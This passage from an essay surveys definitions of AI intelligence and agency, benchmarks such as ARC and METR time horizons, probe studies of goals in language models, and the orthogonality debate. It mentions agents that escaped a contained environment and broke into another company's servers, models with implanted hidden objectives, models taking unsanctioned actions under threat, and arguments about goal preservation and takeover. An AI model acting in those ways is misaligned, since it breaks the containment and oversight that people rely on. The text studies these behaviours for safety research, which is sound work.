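
Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. His definition therefore gives each task a value, which someone has to choose, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people.

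Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this kind of intelligence. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule. The third consists of unfamiliar games. The best AI systems have now essentially solved all three. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

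Under Chollet's definition, intelligence also depends on what these systems knew beforehand, and they learned from far more text than anyone could read. He wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. But GPT-6.2's predecessor also needed little experience within the games, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

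### Testing machines as psychologists test people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides this thinking into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of testing people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

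Goals play only a small part in this definition. Planning "to achieve a specific goal" is one of five parts of reasoning, so a system that could not plan at all would lose at most 10 points. Nothing in the list requires the system to act on its own initiative or care about the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "self-sustaining AI" as AI that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say it may arrive before or after AGI.

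*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the definition for leaving out autonomous agency without specifying whether answering prompts is enough. Someone who hears that a company has built AGI may imagine a tireless employee, but a system could meet this definition and do nothing until asked a question.

### Intelligence as getting what is useful for any goal

Another proposal defines a system as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve ends that are useful for almost any final goal. This keeps goals in the definition without favouring any particular one. A machine that makes paperclips isn't unintelligent because it fails to make staples. But a capable paperclip maker and a capable staple maker would both try to obtain energy, materials and better technology.

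This definition deals with the paperclip machine, but it builds part of the case for AI risk into the meaning of "intelligent". If the word means good at getting resources and influence, then superintelligent systems will get them by definition. Instrumental convergence was supposed to be an empirical claim, which could turn out to be false of the systems people build.

The problem is the phrase "tends to". A system that could take over a power station but prefers to answer questions about botany is, by this definition, less intelligent than one that takes the power station. Similarly, someone who only watched Shah's behaviour might conclude that he couldn't lock up puppies. A system whose only goal was to switch itself off would also count as stupid, however ingeniously it got past its operators' attempts to keep it running. Defining intelligence by what a system *could* obtain would avoid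 this problem, but the definition would then imply nothing about what the system will do.

The definition also makes step 1 of the argument harder to support. High scores in mathematics or on puzzles would no longer show that people are building intelligent systems in the relevant sense. (Critics also accuse existing versions of the argument of changing the meaning of "intelligence" partway through, which is a separate charge.)

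### Intelligence without an agent

Several researchers think people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, a limited budget and a stopping point. One service might design a bridge, another might test the design, and others might develop new services as people needed them. Together the services could do as much as a superintelligent agent, but none would need long-term goals, which would stay with the people who ordered the work.

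In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it would give a probability, but it would have no goal of getting anyone to take or avoid the drug. They also want to use it as a guardrail. It would estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and the action would be blocked if the risk was too high.

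A predictor's answer can affect the world, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests that a predictor is an agent in this respect if it would change its answer because of the effects the answer would have, and not just because the facts had changed. A predictor that reports the same honest estimate whatever people will do with it is not steering events.

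Agency itself can also be divided among separate systems. One could supply the goal, another the awareness of the situation, another the plan, and another the means to carry it out. People already do this when a driver chooses the destination and turns the wheel while a satnav plans the route, or when a doctor acts on the wishes of a patient in a coma. Someone can also plan for a goal without having it, as homeowners do when they work out how a burglar might get in.

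Dividing the work among separate parts would let people inspect each part and replace one without changing the others. But training a very capable planner might accidentally give it goals, which would bias its plans. Parts that are harmless alone may also be harmful in combination. For example, a driver and a satnav together head for the destination and recover from wrong turns, so they form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. If the destination is a bad one, the satnav's lack of goals doesn't make the combined system safe.

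Gardner and Baulin (2025) take a more radical view in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* They think the idea of an agent comes from people's habit of seeing minds like their own, and that intelligence might instead arise in distributed networks or in the physical properties of materials. They call the agency of language-model systems a "facade" because only organisms produce and maintain themselves. However, a system whose agency is a facade can still do harm, and the same is true on Kiefer's view.

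### From answering to acting

Critics of these proposals mostly accept that intelligence without agency is possible, but doubt that it would last. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat passive tools because they can carry out their own recommendations and can learn faster by choosing what to look at and what to try. Chatbots have since become more like agents. As Levine recounts, the first ones answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects.

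Competition also pushes companies to let AI act for them. Levine gives the example of a trading program that outperforms human traders, although even its creators can't explain how it makes money. Firms that let it trade for them will tend to drive out those that don't. A company that limited its AI to answering questions could face the same pressure, unless its customers or the law favoured caution.

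Turning a predictor into an agent may also be easy. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to bring about some result, carry out that action, feed back what happened, and repeat. The combined system would pursue the result even though neither the predictor nor the program has it as a goal.

The 2026 results on ARC's games show that the software around a model can greatly affect its score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize later found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved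 its reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

This is indirect evidence, because even the standard software already ran the model in a loop. It shows that changing the wrapper can turn a mediocre player into an almost perfect one without any retraining. It does not show that any wrapper will work on any model, and the scores of smaller models suggest otherwise:

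| Model | Puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Harder puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small is nearly as good as the leading models at the original puzzles but very bad at the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and that real tasks make the same demands of agents. So a model can be very good at working out answers and still be very bad at finding its way through an unfamiliar situation, which supports Drexler and Bengio's view that one ability can exist without the other.

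But the best models soon had both. The highest score on the games was 30.2% on July 24, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and by November 17 it was 100%. Better software may account for part of the rise. Either way, developers who want a system that only answers questions will now have to prevent others from running it in a loop, because they can no longer assume the loop will fail.

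### Time horizons

Researchers disagree about what a goal is, but they can still measure how much AI systems get done. The evaluation group METR introduced the best-known measure, the task time horizon, in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI system attempt the same tasks. They then estimate how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the human completion time at which that rate is 50%.

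Levine puts the horizon at about sixteen hours as of May 2026, up from a few seconds in 2019. It has doubled roughly every seven months over that period, and faster recently. Even at the average rate, it would reach about 32 hours by December 2026.

The hours measure how hard the task is for people, and the AI system may finish in minutes. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, so an employer who needs near-certainty could rely on the system only for much shorter tasks. The figure also comes from software, where it is unusually easy to check whether something works.

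Levine describes the horizon as a way of tracking agency, but a task can take a person a long time for different reasons. Debugging a large program takes persistence, because each attempt reveals another fault. Answering an obscure technical question might take a person days of reading, but a model that has already learned the material could answer at once. A Scientist AI that never acted could therefore have a long horizon on questions like this.

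The tester also supplies the goal for each task. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could have used the measure to find out how difficult a break-in the agents could carry out, but not whether they would adopt that goal when another agent suggested it.

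## What tests of language models show about finding their goals

METR's tests, like most tests of AI agents, give a system a goal and measure how far it gets. When a system's goal is uncertain, investigators can try to identify it by watching what the system does or by examining what happens inside it. Definitions based on prediction imply that watching is enough, while Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer implies that investigators have to look inside.

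Both methods are convenient to use on language models. Researchers can run one model thousands of times in slightly different situations, and if its weights are public, they can also record and alter its internal activity. But most of these experiments have looked for a goal that the researchers had put in the prompt, which limits what they can show.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

A mouse that always goes to the cheese it can see seems to want cheese. This assumes that the mouse is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what follows without that assumption. They explain behaviour by a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, together with a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour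 and any reward function, some planner connects the two. All four of these mice go to the cheese:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | Takes the best action |
| To avoid cheese | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Goes to cheese whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Takes the best action |

Watching the mouse in more mazes can't show whether it likes cheese, because a mouse that hates cheese and always makes the worst choice will also go straight to it, wherever it is. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in sufficiently varied environments reveals the reward, but their result assumes a particular kind of rationality.

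Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the cheese-hating mouse, however far-fetched it is. Turning "likes cheese and chooses well" into "hates cheese and chooses badly" takes only two changes of sign, so the two explanations are about equally long. "Wants nothing and behaves like this" is even harder to rule out, because any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is longer, so simplicity counts against it. The argument relies on measuring length in a "reasonable" computer language, and nobody has managed to define which languages are reasonable. The same problem affects the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

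Explanations that agree in every maze predict the mouse equally well, but the choice between them matters if a system's competence changes. Suppose a model sometimes leaves security holes in the code it writes. If its goal is to write secure code and the holes are mistakes, a more capable successor with the same goal should leave fewer. If its goal is to leave holes, the successor will hide them better.

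Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that investigators also need "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how they reason. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational.

Even an investigator who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment, because its world-model is hidden too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that aims to make as many patients as possible healthy. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of those two kinds and one of the other three, while treatment B cures both of those two and one of the other three. The AI has learned all this, so it prescribes B, which cures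 more patients.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. The AI has never seen how either treatment works on the other three kinds of patient once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Its experience is compatible with either of these beliefs:

| What the AI believes about the other three kinds | A cures | B cures | AI prescribes |
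|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug, A cures none of them and B cures two | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| With the drug, A cures all of them and B cures none | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a decision after a change like this one. Here it rules out neither A nor B. From what an observer can tell, the AI might expect B to cure up to 80% more of the patients than A, or A to cure up to 40% more than B. Watching the AI in other environments can narrow this range. But if the AI learns only that blood pressure now works differently, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

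An AI might also have picked up its own idea of health during training. If that idea agrees with the official test for at least 90% of the patients who test healthy, A's greatest possible advantage grows from 40% to 64% of patients. If nobody knows how the AI's idea relates to the test, its past behaviour does not limit the range at all.

These limits apply to predicting from old data. Investigators can often test a system in the new situation instead, as Kenton and colleagues' method requires, and this is usually easy with a language model. It is harder if the test would be dangerous or if the model can tell that it is being tested.

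### Telling a lack of effort from a lack of ability

To tell effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability first. For them, goal-directedness is how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

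A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully, but it would score low on maximum entropy goal-directedness because it often fails.

The tasks involve virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. To find out how tall its towers could be, the researchers proceed as follows:

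1. They ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with no tower to build, and record its errors.
2. They take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add errors drawn from that record.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and calculate how tall that tower would really be.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

If towers built at random average 15 centimetres, this calculation gives 17, and the model's own towers average 16.5, then the model's score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

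In another task, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The hardest version also leaves out the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the task was to build a tower than when it was only to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, generated a comment that it should probably take more measurements, and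 built a poor pair of towers anyway.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities allowed. All eight models are now far behind the leading ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

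The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones, which is the kind of assumption the two call for. If a model also holds back on the short tasks, the method will underestimate its ability and score it too high. Low scores could also occur because models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through all the steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause.

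A low score could also mean that the model is pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide, and prompted it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible.

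The model chose a best move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. Its results did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the map, swapped the start with the goal, or exchanged rows and columns. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the maze, since a habit such as favouring moves to the right would have changed the results.

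When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

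Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would make it a little like Langosco's system, which collected keys it didn't need. But the prompt for these mazes included the rule that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door, so the model may have been overapplying that instruction. Repeating the test without mentioning keys would help settle this.

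The researchers then trained probes on the model's activity just before it started reasoning about a move and just after it finished:

| What the probe tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is on each square of the map | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |

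The reconstructed maps were blurry. The probe's best guess for the goal was less than two squares off on average, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Reasoning seems to replace information about the surroundings with information about what to do next. However, the probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better from activity before reasoning than after it, though it got all five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

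The reconstructed maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, as if the model had been heading for the goal's location on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in open areas. Overall, the real map predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did.

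Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that probes can read by replacing some of its activity with activity from a map on which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but doing it at every layer at once did. The information that guides the model is therefore probably spread over many layers, and it's unclear how much of what the probes read has any effect.

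A more basic limitation is that the goal was in the prompt. A probe that finds the square marked G shows that the model encodes G's location, but the model might encode it just as well if its task were to avoid G or to count the walls. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same maps with different tasks and looking for activity that changes with the task.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model in a similar maze and tried to separate its beliefs, its preferences and the way it turns them into actions. They read its beliefs with probes and inferred its preferences from 3,194 of its decisions. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted these beliefs and preferences better than before, even though the probes located the model less precisely. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way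 and then walked into it.

Inserting a sentence into the model's written reasoning had a much larger effect than altering its activity. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice of move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its first choice had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 95% or more. But when they pushed its activity in a direction associated with a particular move, it made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a push in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues note that the model may still use this activity in ways that their edits did not affect.

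To separate beliefs from preferences, they also have to assume that the model is rational in the sense that it usually moves to whichever neighbouring square it values most. The preferences they inferred predicted 45% of the moves they had held back for testing, compared with 25% for guessing. So when the model seems to act against its preferences, the inferred preferences may be wrong.

### Probes on weights and probes on activity

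Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort points into two groups, each on one of two versions of the task that drew points from different distributions. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which version it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because there are too many ways to implement the same goal.

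This result is weak evidence against probing the activity of a large model. Networks with very different weights can do the same thing, just as multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 3 and then by 2. A classifier given only the weights has to treat all these variants as equivalent. Arghal and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing a single model's activity on many different inputs. Rajcic and Søgaard also say their type of classifier may explain the failure. Their experiment is more relevant to whether a probe that works on one model will work on another.

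In an early attempt to measure goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera (2024, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*) found a signal that was shared by separately trained versions of a model. They trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions learned from every token (roughly, every word) of the text, and others from just one random token in each example. A classifier trained on these versions' activity could also tell the two kinds apart when they had been trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed versions that had learned from ten tokens per example between the two.

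Xu and Rivera use this difference as a stand-in for goal-directedness, because a system that rarely gets a reward has to look further ahead to earn it. But predicting one random token takes no more foresight than predicting all of them. The classifier may instead have detected how much the training had changed the model. Their result suggests that a model's activity contains traces of how people trained it, but this is far weaker evidence than identifying a goal would be.

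### Goals that no prompt supplied

The Hugging Face agents took their goal from another agent, and people who worry about AI risk are even more concerned about goals that arise in training. Some studies from 2026 examine situations closer to these.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through simulated tasks, removed their goal by replacing the task description with "xxxx", and told them they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried on without asking in 81% of its responses in household tasks, 37% in science tasks and 95% in online shopping. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, but 29% when it had a real choice to make.

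An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf will often put the book on the shelf. It may only be continuing a familiar sequence, or it may have reasonably guessed that whoever sent it there wanted the book shelved, though anyone watching would assume that this was its goal.

Liu and colleagues found clearer signs of mere continuation when they trained smaller models on examples of such tasks. With more training, the models became more likely to repeat the action from the original example even when the researchers had replaced the task with one that the action did not suit. One model generated text giving its task as putting two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A model's stated goal can therefore be a poor guide to its next action.

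Models can also infer a goal from hints. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiate with colleagues over who does which work. Their instructions are deliberately vague, and each agent ends up pursuing a goal inferred from its user's messages. The agents rarely made things up outright, and the paper compares this mild misbehaviour with the Hugging Face incident. Even in that incident, agents that had already escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them refused to email a real person, on the grounds that the message was probably unwanted. The refusal provides evidence about the agents' goals that the break-in does not, because an agent that cared only about getting in would have sent the email.

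Researchers can look for such limits by systematically changing the situation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that models take more unsanctioned actions when they face a threat or a conflict between goals. This finding helps predict when models will misbehave, but agents with many different goals might react to a threat in the same way.

Another approach is to compare a model's answers at successive stages of training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a language model to identify what the changes seem to optimize for, such as more specific details. This may reveal what the training rewarded, but the finished system may pursue something else in a new setting, as Langosco's experiment with keys shows.

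Other researchers try to read unstated goals from a model's activity. *PRISM* (2026) trains a separate interpreter to turn that activity into a list of the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals that the model represents. This could help when the prompt doesn't reveal what is guiding the model. But a model can represent an instruction without following it, just as the model in Okcu and colleagues' maze recognised a wall but still moved into it.

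*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that avoids the main weakness of the maze experiments. The researchers start with a model that was given a hidden objective, such as a secret word, through extra training. They subtract the original model's activity from the new model's and translate the difference into words. Their prompts never mention the objective or trigger the behaviour, so any information about it must come from the activity. They compare the results with those of an investigator who can give both models up to five prompts but cannot see inside either one.

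In this test, the researchers know the hidden objective and can check whether the method found it. If a goal emerged by accident during ordinary training, developers could compare the model with an earlier version of itself, but they would have no known answer to check against. They would have to test the suspected goal by using it to predict what the model will do in an untried situation.

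## Whether the case for AI risk uses one meaning of intelligence throughout

The orthogonality thesis implies that developers can't count on very intelligent systems to have good goals, which gives them more reason to search for hidden ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Almost any level of intelligence could therefore, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. The paper's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible.

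Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone can be very intelligent in this sense and still want absurd things. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no view on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

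In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many of them, and a machine that valued paperclips for themselves could do the same thinking without the money. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and in the physical world.

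### The charge that the argument uses two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on Bostrom's definition. They object to what people do with it. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
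3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity will come to an end.

When defenders explain the claim about control, they describe superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. When they explain orthogonality, they mean instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a goal and takes the goal as given. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense of the word. But an argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid, and they doubt that either meaning works for both:

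| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would the AI escape control? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because it stays within its task | Yes |
| General | Yes | Doubtful, because it can reconsider its goals |

The doubt about general intelligence rests on a comparison with humans. A person raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, decide that it wasn't, and stop. Something much better at thinking than we are should also be able to question its goal and give it up.

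The doubt about instrumental intelligence comes from programs such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person and threatens nobody. It has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking which battles are worth fighting. They then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", and ask why it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

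They don't conclude that AI is safe. Instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they say they may have overlooked a sound argument.

Since 2021, AI systems have become much better at stepping outside the frame of a task. The Hugging Face agents, for example, treated another company's servers as part of their test. An agent has to look beyond the task's frame to see that breaking into those servers might help, but it doesn't have to question whether the test is worth passing. A system may therefore have one of the two abilities that Müller and Cannon group under "general intelligence" without having the other.

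### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and he takes them in turn:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.
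- It is able to reflect but doesn't. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though how often may depend on its design.
- It reflects but doesn't revise them. This is his own answer, with a few exceptions.
- It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because an AI system's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

He argues for the third possibility by imagining a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its standard is still paperclips. So it works out which choice would lead to more paperclips, and in most situations the answer is to keep the goal it has.

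The exceptions are bargains and threats. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code gives it an ultimatum. If the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The machine changes its goal because that serves its original goal of having more paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal in this way, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a separate kind.

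He answers the point about the improved AlphaGo by distinguishing two senses in which a system can have access to a thought. It may be able to consider whether the thought is true or, in the stronger sense, to come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would keep it from believing so. It could likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but if "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false and the system would not come to believe it.

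This works only if words like "utility" and "better" refer to the system's own goal, and Häggström recognizes that a moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, would object. He says such truths could stop the machine only if they existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but admits that if it holds, his argument fails. He had told the biologist Patrik Lindenfors that a machine which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never really have had the paperclip goal. He concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable goals are possible.

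Even if the Tall Order holds, humans might not survive. If it were objectively true that only pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström concludes that uncertainty about morality lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10%, and there is a one in five chance that objective morality would restrain the machine, the risk is still 8%.

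### A machine that understands ethics and makes paperclips

Müller and Cannon posted their paper on a forum where many defenders of the argument write, and asked for criticism. They accepted one correction, that most defenders think superintelligent AI could escape human control, not that it certainly would. Another critic offered AIXI as a counterexample, since it is superintelligent and its goal never changes. Müller and Cannon answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that a system could reason about its goals and still keep them.

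The main disagreement was over what orthogonality rules out. Müller and Cannon took it to imply that a system with a bad goal cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. Their critics replied that orthogonality limits only what we can infer about which considerations will motivate a system, not what the system can consider or know.

Suppose a paperclip-making machine finds a hospital full of steel beds. When someone asks whether it may take them, it explains better than any philosopher could why this would be wrong, and it correctly predicts who would suffer. It also calculates that the beds would make two million paperclips, so it takes them.

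The paperclip machine's intelligence has no defect by Bostrom's definition. The machine also has superhuman general intelligence, if that means being able to think well about everything people think about, including ethics. It falls short only if intelligence includes being motivated by the right goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a conception close to this, in which the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing is a form of intelligence. We have good reason to want machines with that ability, since they could object to a bad assignment. But a definition that also requires acting on the answer would only stop us from calling the paperclip machine intelligent, without changing what it does.

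*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon, centres on the distinction between being good at saying what one ought to do and being motivated to do it. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at the first and still lack the motivation. Dung also thinks the Tall Order would give less protection than Häggström supposes. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must be motivated to do it. They usually say that people who talk expertly about morality without caring about it are not making genuine moral judgements. They can say the same about the superintelligence. It would then lack genuine moral judgement for a reason unrelated to how well it reasons, which Dung calls "not comforting".

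Many experts accept part of the Tall Order. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject the claim about motivation, so the true figure is probably lower. Philosophers also disagree about whether the machine is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, some hold that practical rationality consists only of choosing suitable means to one's ends, in which case refusing to act morally need not be irrational.

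### Whether reflection changes goals, and in which direction

People change their goals after thinking about them, and anyone defending orthogonality has to explain why a machine wouldn't. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either, or that people and AI systems may just differ. Häggström suggests that we change our minds because we don't know what we want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

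*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues against the idea that a rational agent must protect its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, so instrumental rationality doesn't forbid her to let the goal go.

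In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides against the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Other critics point out that much depends on how an agent evaluates the future. It may judge every day by the goal it has now, or each day by the goal it will have on that day. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for two days, and can change its goal after the first:

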